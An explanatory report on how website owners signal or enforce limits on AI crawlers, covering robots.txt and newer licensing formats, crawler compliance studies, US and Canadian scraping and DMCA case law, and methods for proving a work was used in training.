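Few people would sue over a single web page, so most website owners start by telling crawlers what they may fetch. They can publish a notice, which a crawler's operator can ignore, or put up a technical barrier such as a login page. A notice costs almost nothing and leaves the pages open to readers. A barrier stops more crawlers but inconveniences readers. American law treats notices and barriers very differently.

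### The robots.txt file

The usual notice is a text file called robots.txt. Web developers devised the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. A newspaper might put this file on its site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
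```

A compliant crawler requests this file first and looks for its own name, or "user agent". GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should fetch nothing, because a single slash stands for the whole site. Googlebot may fetch every page. The asterisk covers all other crawlers, which may fetch everything except the subscribers' pages. A new AI company's crawler can therefore take every free article without breaking the rules until somebody at the newspaper learns its name and adds it to the file.

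The newspaper's server doesn't enforce these terms. If GPTBot requests an article anyway, the server sends it as it would to a reader. The crawler stays away only if its operator has programmed it to. Operators have some reasons to do so. A company that breaks a public promise to comply may be blocked or sued, and one that relies on the EU's exception for commercial text and data mining must respect valid opt-outs.

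The format also has no field for a purpose, so an owner can't write "search but not training" in it. Developers have partly solved this by using a separate crawler name for each job. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, builds its search index with OAI-SearchBot and fetches pages for individual users with ChatGPT-User. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Googlebot fetches the page, and Google checks whether the site has listed Google-Extended before using the page for training.

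Website owners quickly began using robots.txt to restrict AI developers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for consent and payment, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in several large training datasets in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 per cent of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The paper also reports that OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often forbid by name and also the one they most often allow by name. Some owners evidently want to keep OpenAI out and others want it to visit, perhaps on conditions, but owners cannot state conditions in robots.txt.

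### Formats that state a purpose or a price

Publishers and engineers have designed several formats that let owners state more detailed terms. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, designed the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) with the EU opt-out in mind. It has two main settings. One is 1 if the owner reserves the right to mine the work and 0 if not. The other gives the address of a policy, where a developer can find the owner's contact details and licence terms. An owner can put these settings in a file for the whole site, in the code of a single page or in the information that the server sends with a page. The protocol also has versions for e-books and PDF files, so the reservation can stay with a copy that leaves the website.

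In early 2025, the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on a vocabulary of uses and decide how to attach a preference to a page. In one 2025 draft, an owner who objects to training would add the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt or send it with each page. Unlike a ban on GPTBot, this line applies to every developer, including those the owner has never heard of. The vocabulary was harder to settle than the syntax, partly because search engines now use AI models to rank pages and write summaries, so search and AI are difficult to define as separate uses. Under the drafts, a preference creates no legal right or prohibition by itself.

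Really Simple Licensing (RSL) comes closest to a contract. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed it at its launch in September 2025, and its designers published the first full version that December. A website owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file. The file lists the permitted uses, such as search or training, and the conditions for each. The owner can allow a use for free, require credit, or charge each time a crawler fetches a page or an AI system uses the content in an answer. When the full version came out, none of the leading AI developers had publicly committed to following it.

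In *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief partly funded by Meta, the economist Bartłomiej Biga argues that an opt-out works only if software can read it and its validity is beyond doubt. A developer with a billion pages can't have lawyers read the terms of every site. A strict standard would also benefit developers by excluding owners who objected in ordinary words. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found low adoption of newer signals such as "NoAI", a tag that artists can attach to their pages.

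### Charging for each page

A price in a file is still only a notice. To make crawlers pay, somebody has to withhold the page until the operator agrees. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began testing such a service in July 2025 under the name "pay per crawl". Requests pass through Cloudflare's servers before they reach the website, which lets the company refuse some of them. A request from an AI crawler goes through these steps:

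1. Cloudflare identifies the crawler. A name alone proves little, because anyone can send requests under the name GPTBot. The operator therefore signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against a matching key that the operator has published.
2. Cloudflare looks up the site owner's choice for this crawler, which may be free access, a charge or a block.
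3. If the owner has blocked the crawler, Cloudflare refuses the request. If the owner charges, Cloudflare answers with the code "402 Payment Required" and a price, say one cent.
4. If the operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request with the agreed price attached. Cloudflare then sends the page, records the charge, and later collects the money and passes it to the owner. A crawler can save a step by naming the most it will pay in its first request.

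Charging crawlers for each page they fetch avoids separate negotiations with each site. It suits retrieval, which needs fresh pages every day, better than training. Paying to fetch a page doesn't automatically include permission to train on it, keep it for years or pass it to another company, so the two sides still have to agree on licence terms.

A larger weakness is that the service can charge only the crawlers it recognises. If disguised crawlers get for free the pages that honest operators pay for, the charge gives operators a reason to disguise their crawlers. The website owner can challenge all suspicious visitors, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. But such puzzles annoy readers, and advances in AI have made them easier for programs to solve, as Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*.

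### How often crawlers obey

Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran the most detailed public test of whether crawlers respect robots.txt. They changed the robots.txt file on a busy Duke website every two weeks in early 2025. The original file disallowed only three minor parts of the site. The second added a request to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third allowed most crawlers into only one section, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for them. The last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot.

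Crawlers complied less as the rules got stricter. On average, 62 per cent of their behaviour respected the 30-second wait, while 31 per cent of their requests respected the partial ban and 26 per cent the total ban. Under the total ban, compliance was 77 per cent for crawlers that collect AI training data, 35 per cent for AI search crawlers and 1 per cent for automated browsers running without a screen, which often belong to scrapers that don't identify themselves.

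Compliance varied widely between companies, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of each crawler's requests that followed the rules. Under the total ban, crawlers were allowed to request only the robots.txt file.

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | Partial ban | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
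| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

GPTBot obeyed the stricter rule perfectly but the milder one poorly, possibly because it was using an old copy of robots.txt during the partial ban. Google recommends checking the file every 24 hours, but fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers on the university's other sites checked it at least once every week. Apple may not be entirely responsible for Applebot's poor result, because Kim and colleagues found signs that some scrapers use the names of reputable crawlers.

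One university site over eight weeks is a narrow basis for judging the whole web, and some crawlers made only a few visits. Developers did better in a smaller test that Kim and colleagues cite. Seven AI crawlers visited that site, and all but Bytespider obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. TollBit sells tools for charging crawlers, so it profits from concern about them. It reported that AI crawlers ignored robots.txt in 13 per cent of their requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3 per cent at the end of 2024. That percentage isn't comparable with the Duke figures, because most of its customers' pages were not under a total ban.

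A website owner can reasonably expect several of the biggest AI developers to respect a clear and complete ban on the crawlers they run under their own names. The evidence is much worse for partial bans and for scrapers that don't identify themselves. Server logs also don't show whether a developer later bought the same pages from one of those scrapers.

### Copies on other sites

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file would not fully protect a work, because it applies to a web address and not to the work itself. Suppose a travel writer sells an article to a newspaper that forbids all AI crawlers. A news portal republishes it under licence, a reader pastes it into a forum and an advertising site steals it. If none of those three sites bans crawlers, a crawler that obeys robots.txt can collect the article from all of them. Judge Bansal told ANI that its subscribers could block crawlers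 too, but a subscriber may not want to if it values its place in AI search results more than ANI's licence income.

Many authors don't control the sites where their work appears. A photographer who posts pictures on a social network can't edit the network's robots.txt file, and the network may want to sell those pictures as training data. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. If a platform sets the terms, the people who created the works may not be paid.

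Blocking a crawler also doesn't affect copies made earlier. The non-profit Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008 and offers them free to anyone, and AI developers have used its archive heavily. OpenAI did not announce the name GPTBot until August 2023. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot immediately kept it from collecting new articles, but copies of old ones remained in Common Crawl's archive and in datasets that developers had built from it. The newspaper can ask Common Crawl to remove its pages, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

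An owner could attach the terms to the work itself, for instance in an image's metadata, instead of relying on a site-wide file such as robots.txt. This helps when a copy keeps the metadata, but many websites delete it when they shrink an image, and pasting an article into a forum copies only the text.

Owners who block crawlers can also lose readers. Google lets a site refuse AI training through its Google-Extended signal and still appear in search, so Cloudflare's claim, quoted in *terms.txt*, that a small site has to choose between allowing AI training and losing its visibility is too strong for Google. But the signal doesn't keep articles out of the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. To do that, an owner has to block Googlebot or forbid text previews altogether, which makes the ordinary search listing less attractive.

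The value of that listing may be shrinking. The same paper describes a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI summary and in 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source the summary cited in 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear for different kinds of question. For many publishers, though, even reduced traffic from Google is worth more than any training licence they could sell.

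### Terms of service

A notice can't physically stop a crawler, so its force depends on the law. In the United States, the obvious basis is contract law. A website can forbid AI training in its terms of service and argue that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. This argument is strongest against a company that opened an account and clicked "I agree", and weaker against one whose crawler never logged in, when the terms were only linked at the bottom of the page. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in a suit over scraping by the company Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public data without logging in.

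A website's contract claim may fail even if the contract is valid, because American contract law comes from the states and the federal Copyright Act overrides some state claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), federal law overrides a claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different from one for copying. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) notes that appeals courts disagree about whether a broken promise is enough to make that difference. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York decided that it was not and rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

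Whether a contract can forbid training matters most if training turns out to be fair use. If it isn't, a publisher that owns its articles can sue for copyright infringement and hardly needs the contract. If it is, the publisher would be using the contract to forbid what copyright law allows. Developers object that any website could then override fair use by adding a sentence to its terms. Publishers answer that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it, and that people often agree not to do things the law allows, as in confidentiality agreements.

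Two California cases came out in opposite ways. In one, Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed a 2024 suit by the social network X against Bright Data for scraping public posts. Alsup thought X was trying to build a private copyright system over posts whose copyright belonged to its users. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* reports that he quoted an earlier appeals court decision about the risk of "information monopolies" if platforms could decide who may collect public data.

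Reddit did better against Anthropic. It sued in a California state court, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law overrode every claim. In March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back. The judge noted that Reddit's user agreement also limits how visitors may access the site, forbids conduct that strains its servers and helps protect its users' privacy, none of which is simply a ban on copying. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), the ruling suggests that user agreements and technical safeguards can make AI companies liable independently of copyright.

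Reddit also alleged that Anthropic had publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site, and the judge let that allegation support a claim of unfair competition. If Reddit can prove it, a voluntary promise to obey robots.txt could become enforceable in California. A developer that had made no such promise would be safe from this particular claim, which gives developers a reason not to make one.

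After the federal ruling, Anthropic told the state judge in August that the case was still really a copyright dispute, Amy Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*. The judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

Reddit's defence of its claims has a drawback for owners who want a licence fee. A claim about server load or users' privacy is more likely to survive because it isn't really about copying, but for the same reason a court may measure the loss by the cost of the extra traffic or the harm to users rather than the text's value as training data. A contract also gives the website no claim against a developer that got the articles from somebody else and never visited the site.

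The federal law against unauthorised computer access is only a partial substitute for contract law. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited its use in a case about AI agents visiting Amazon's website. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which are a matter of contract law.

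### Getting round a barrier

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It appeals to website owners because they can claim damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing without proving a loss, and courts generally don't require them to have registered the work. A blogger who could claim only a few cents for an unregistered page under ordinary copyright rules could, in principle, claim much more if a developer bypassed a barrier to get it.

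Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, tried to use this law to enforce robots.txt. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use the file to block its crawler, GPTBot, then reprogrammed GPTBot to ignore the file after finding that obeying it slowed its work. Judge Stein rejected the claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't stop people from walking on the lawn (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

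In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), Judge Stein ruled that robots.txt does not control access to a website, even assuming that everything the publisher Ziff Davis alleged was true. He reasoned that a measure controls access only if a visitor must supply some information or go through some process to get in, such as entering a password. A crawler can get past robots.txt without doing either. The file affects only crawlers whose makers chose to have them read it, and Stein thought it made no difference that all reputable makers do. Ziff Davis offered to add more detail to its allegations, but Stein refused three days later.

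The statute penalises breaking through a control, not ignoring a request, so the claim failed even though Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI knew what the file meant and deliberately disregarded it. If every machine-readable request counted as a control, a site could make it unlawful to read a public page with any program it disliked, including one that checks prices or archives news. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), Stein also found that copyright law overrode Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment.

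A barrier that tests visitors has fared better. Google uses SearchGuard, a system of CAPTCHAs and other checks, to keep programs out of its search results. Reddit alleges that the company SerpApi sells a tool that gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that the AI search company Perplexity used it to collect extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results. SerpApi and Perplexity replied that SearchGuard can't control access to text that anyone can read for free.

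In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, who sits in the same New York court as Stein, let most of Reddit's case go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he drew a comparison with a door that uses face recognition to admit only the residents of a house. Such a door can control access even though some people walk through it every day. The ruling came before any trial, so Reddit still has to prove what the two companies did.

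The decision could matter to far more websites than those with paywalls. A newspaper whose articles are free to read could have a plausible claagainst a developer that gets round its system for challenging suspected bots. Engelmayer also held that the law lets any injured person sue, so Reddit could sue over posts that its users own. In California, a judge dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences from copyright owners, and so had not shown that they had authorised the barrier. Reddit, by contrast, could point to specific duties in its contract with Google to protect Reddit's content.

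American courts disagree about whether an owner must show that bypassing an access barrier was linked to copyright infringement. If no link is necessary, a developer could win on fair use and still owe damages for bypassing a CAPTCHA to get the articles. If a link is necessary, a finding of fair use might defeat both claims. Engelmayer didn't choose between these views, because he thought Reddit's allegations were sufficient under either.

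Canada has its own law against bypassing technical protection, and Canadian publishers are trying to use it. On 6 October 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, the Globe and Mail and the Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario. According to the Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026), they allege that Anthropic copied their articles to develop Claude, broke their websites' terms of service and bypassed measures that restrict copying. They also say Anthropic still fetches their pages to answer users' questions. The publishers have not yet proved these allegations.

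The same companies and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada had sued OpenAI in 2024. JD Supra's *Canadian News Outlets Seek What Could Amount to Billions From OpenAI* reports that they accused OpenAI of evading safeguards including paywalls, subscriptions and copyright disclaimers. Under Stein's reasoning, a paywall would qualify as an access control and a disclaimer would not, but the Ontario judges will apply Canadian law and need not follow him.

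### Removed copyright notices

Some owners have tried a different part of the DMCA, section 1202, which forbids removing "copyright management information" such as the author's name, a copyright notice or the terms of a licence. Bersh (2026) explains in *Beyond Infringement* that Congress wanted these terms to stay with a work as people copied it across the internet. That would help an author whose article has spread to sites she doesn't control. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, which is higher than for bypassing a barrier.

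A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under this section. They had published code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under licences that let anyone reuse it as long as they kept the author's name and the licence text. The companies trained the coding assistant Copilot on code from the site. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes gave users almost exact copies of their code without the names or licences.

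The Ninth Circuit rejected the programmers' claim on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), Judge Eric Miller accepted that they faced a real enough risk of harm to sue. But he held that Copilot produces new code that never had a notice, rather than removing a notice from an existing copy. The programmer's code reaches the user without her name either way, but the distinction follows from the word "remove". Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had argued against stretching a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

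Publishers had supported the programmers. Their trade association, STM, objected to the trial judge's requirement that the output be identical to the original. It argued that this would leave written works poorly protected, because a small change of wording could defeat a claim. Under the ruling, an author can still sue for ordinary infringement if a model repeats her work, but she can claim statutory damages only if she has registered it.

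The judges refused to consider the programmers' other argument, that the companies had removed notices earlier, while preparing the code for training. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not raised this theory clearly enough in time. The theory fits the statute better, because a developer that deletes bylines and copyright lines from its dataset removes them from an existing copy. In New York, Sookman notes, Stein allowed Ziff Davis to pursue a claim that OpenAI had intentionally removed such information.

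An owner who makes this argument must also show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that removing the notice would enable or conceal infringement. If training is fair use, the developer can argue that there was no infringement to conceal, and the owner may have to rely on the model's output. The owner also needs evidence that the developer's copy had a notice and that the cleaning software deleted it, but normally only the developer has the files that would show this.

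## How an owner proves that a work was used

A developer's own files would usually show whether it used a work, but an owner has to start building a case before seeing them. In *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, Shimel (2026) writes that his company, the technology news publisher Techstrong, can't tell which AI companies used its articles or how often. OpenAI describes its sources only in broad categories, such as publicly available information on the internet. A publisher in this position doesn't know whom to bill and can't check a developer's assurance that it didn't use the publisher's articles.

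What an owner has to prove depends on the claim. Downloading a work is copying, so an owner who sues over the download needn't show that the developer trained on it. An owner who wants a fee for training has to show that the work was used for training. In both cases, the owner also has to prove that they own the right.

### Server logs and published datasets

A website's server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's internet address and the name the visitor gave. If a visitor using the name GPTBot and an address that OpenAI lists as its own fetched an article, the publisher has good evidence that OpenAI obtained a copy. The log doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on the copy, and it doesn't record copies taken from other sites.

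*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes a way to link an unknown scraper to a chatbot. The researchers built websites from 20 templates, each with ten blanks, and filled the blanks with different words for each visiting scraper. One scraper might receive "ice cream" and another "pie". If a chatbot later answers a question about the site with "pie", the page probably reached it through the second scraper. A newspaper can't print different facts for every visitor, though, so it would have to create separate pages for the test. The chatbot may also have looked up the page to answer the question, in which case the result proves retrieval, not training.

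File-sharing networks provide another kind of evidence, because anyone who joins can see the IP addresses of those sharing a file. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, used records of these addresses to accuse Meta of downloading its videos to train AI. Meta replied that the evidence was too weak, because an address identifies a network but doesn't show why a file was downloaded, and an employee or visitor could have downloaded the films for private viewing. Judge Eumi Lee said at a hearing that the alleged copying could "arguably go beyond mere coincidence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seems Leery of Meta's Bid to Toss Porn Copyright Suit* (2026).

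The easiest good evidence for an owner to get is a dataset that the developer has publicly named. MosaicML, which the software company Databricks bought in 2023, published a table of the training data for its MPT models. One entry was RedPajama-Books, which included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Authors who found their titles in Books3 could therefore connect them to MPT through RedPajama-Books. Saveri Law Firm, which sued on their behalf, sets out this argument in *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*.

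The authors had no such table for DBRX, a later Databricks model. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors’ Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reports that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed their claim about it in August 2025 as "far too generalized". Three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Judge Lee dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. These rulings give developers a reason to publish less. Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, but five months later it described the Llama 2 data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

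### Documents from a lawsuit

Once an American lawsuit gets past the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents and sworn answers from the other, a process called discovery. The authors suing Databricks used discovery to save their claim about DBRX. Their older claim about MPT had continued, which gave them access to Databricks' files. They rewrote the DBRX claim with what they found, and Breyer let it go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

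Owners can get access to training data through discovery. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge approved an agreement requiring the image company Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model. The copies go into cloud storage controlled by lawyers for Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios. The studios can then search for their own films rather than infer from Midjourney's output that they were used. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports that the judge in the publishers' case ordered Anthropic to hand over the text of two pirated book collections and unredacted briefs from *Bartz*.

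Unlike tests of a model, documents can also show who made a decision and what they knew. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent two pirate libraries, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted.

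Discovery helps only owners who can pay for years of litigation, and confidentiality orders usually stop their lawyers from telling other owners what they found. Judges also limit whom a plaintiff can get evidence from. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that a judge refused to let the plaintiffs obtain evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about torrenting, licensing and the market. Discovery in most European courts is narrower than in American ones, so owners there depend more on what anyone can observe from outside.

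### Output that reproduces the work

If a model can recite a long passage from a book, it almost certainly had that passage in its training data. The Munich judges reasoned this way about song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers usually count a match only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have supplied the words.

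Some owners can easily show that a model reproduces their book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. Cooper and other colleagues had earlier extracted nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the experts in *Kadrey* got only tiny fragments of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama. These results are compatible because models memorise mainly text that appears often in their training data, and passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web. This kind of proof therefore works best for famous authors, and a model's failure to reproduce a book doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

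A match also doesn't show where the developer got the text. It may have come from a pirate library, a purchased e-book or thousands of fan pages, and the source can decide an American case. Some matches don't come from training. ANI's examples in Delhi, for instance, were newer than the models' training data.

A dispute in 2026 shows how much a measured result depends on the method. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave three leading models further training on one author's books, then tested them on books not included in that training. It divided each test book into excerpts of about 300 to 500 words and asked the model to write each excerpt 100 times from a summary. It then counted the share of the book's words that appeared anywhere in the output as part of a run of at least five matching words. Across 243 book-model pairs, the highest shares were 85 to 90 per cent.

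Cooper considers the measure invalid. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, so many five-word runs will match by chance. "Two cups on the table" could appear in many novels. If that phrase appears once in the output and six times in the book, the measure counts all six. The summaries also often repeat phrases from the book, and the researchers removed only overlaps of five words or more. They didn't run the same procedure on books that the models could not have seen, which would have shown how high the score can get without memorisation.

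Cooper published the criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in court. Cooper helped to develop competing measures and so is not a neutral critic, but the missing comparison is a serious gap. The gap doesn't affect the study's longest matches, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Some of them ran to hundreds of consecutive words. An owner can rely on those passages, but not on a claim that the model holds 85 per cent of the book.

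In the MosaicML case, the defendants asked the judge to exclude a witness because he had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised the authors' works and repeated its answers, according to Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026). The authors responded that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert, Mealey's reported in August.

### Membership inference

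Models never reproduce most works in recognisable form, so researchers have looked for less direct evidence that a work was used. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the words in its training texts. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model predicts a text so well that it probably trained on it.

The tester needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. A press release full of clichés is easy to predict even for a model that never saw it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe a case in which the comparison is sound. Suppose a newspaper prints a random nine-digit number under each article. If the developer never copied an article, the model has no reason to favour its number over the other possible ones. The newspaper ranks the possible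 numbers by how probable the model makes them, and alleges copying only if the real number is among the top *k*. With *N* possible numbers, the risk of a false accusation is

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so if the newspaper sets *k* at 1,000, it will accuse an innocent developer at most one time in a million.

An ordinary article has no such set of equally likely alternatives. The only direct way to measure the error rate would be to retrain the model many times without the article, which even the developer would find far too expensive. Many researchers instead compared texts that a model had probably trained on with texts written after its training ended. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from after the start of 2023. Membership tests did well on it, but the older and newer articles also differed in their wording.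 *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that classified the articles only by which words they contained, without consulting the model. It recognised 94.7 per cent of the older articles while mislabelling 5 per cent of the newer ones. The membership tests may likewise have been detecting an article's age. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had traced earlier successes to the same flaw.

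Wang and colleagues used open models whose developers had published the training data and its order. They took a version of each model saved partway through training and compared texts it had already processed with texts still to come. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed systematically only in whether the model had processed them. None of six published tests for detecting training texts did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

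Tests that use more computing power do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to learn how predictions change when a text is left out, using 128 of them for each test. No owner could do this for a model the size of ChatGPT. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried an easier target, a finished model given three more rounds of training on a small extra dataset. They also tested what happens if the developer rewords the texts before training.

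The table gives the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text that the model wasn't trained on. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

| What the researchers tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Six low-cost tests, texts differing only in whether the model had seen them | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| One costly test using 128 comparison models, normal training | 0.55 to 0.70 |
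| Average of eight tests after extra training, original texts | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| The same eight tests, reworded texts | 0.56 to 0.60 |

A court would care more about false accusations than about the average score. When Ertan and colleagues set their tests to flag only 1 per cent of unused texts, the tests caught 4 to 6 per cent of the original texts that the model had trained on. Given 1,000 used articles and 1,000 unused ones, they would correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about 10. Some individual tests did better, and heavier extra training left clearer traces even of reworded texts. Ertan and colleagues still conclude that membership inference is not enough by itself to prove use. They point out that *Bartz* depended on documents and Anthropic's admissions and involved no technical analysis of the model.

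Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. A model usually goes through its huge training set only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on it. The distinction between used and unused texts is also unclear, because an article the developer never copied may share whole paragraphs with one it did. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

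An author may do better by testing a whole body of work, since many weak signals can add up to a clear one. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a procedure in which a blogger gives an arbitrator both published posts and unpublished ones in the same style, and the arbitrator checks whether the model predicts the published posts better. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports high detection rates for a related method that needs only the model's text output. Its false positive rate was 5 per cent, so at that rate an owner relying on it would wrongly accuse one in twenty developers who had not used the work. Also, few authors keep comparable unpublished writing. Zhang and colleagues add that other people quote and discuss a published text, so a model may predict it better than an unpublished draft even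 if the developer never copied the author's page.

They instead recommend random identifiers, hidden watermarks or long passages that the model recites. An owner has to add an identifier or a watermark before a crawler copies the work, so neither helps with works that developers already hold.

### Whose work it is

An owner who can prove use may still lack the right to sue or be paid. In the United States, only the owner of the exclusive right at issue can sue, and several people may hold rights in one web page. A travel article might have a freelance writer's text, an agency's photograph and comments from forty readers. The writer's contract may not mention AI training, just as the freelancers' contracts in *Tasini* didn't mention databases. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, says an ordinary book contract leaves the right to license training with the author. Some publishers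 read their contracts differently, and a developer that pays the wrong party doesn't get a valid license.

Reddit's users own their posts but give Reddit a broad licence to pass them on, so a developer sued by a user may have a valid licence from Reddit.

Questions of ownership can also prevent a class action, in which a few owners sue on behalf of many. The court must find that the issues the owners share outweigh their individual ones. A filing on Google's side in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) defends an expert who says that ownership and registration raise "myriad work-specific factual and legal issues". If judges agree, many owners will have to sue individually or not sue.

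Much web text has no owner that anyone can find. Someone who wrote a guide to repairing bicycles under a nickname in 2009 may have died or forgotten it, but the copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. The page may also be gone. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer available, though copies of many survive in crawlers' archives. The EU and the United Kingdom have schemes for using works whose owners can't be found, but they require a diligent search for each owner, which a developer can't do for a billion pages. Even in music, where registers of owners have long existed, streaming services have collected royalties that they couldn't match to an owner.

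### Disclosure rules

Several governments want developers to reveal the sources of their training data. This would help owners find out who used their work, though it would not help developers find the owners. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) sets out what the summary must contain. The company describes its public and private datasets, names the large public ones and its crawlers, and says when it collected the data. It also lists the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped. A smaller company lists the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026.

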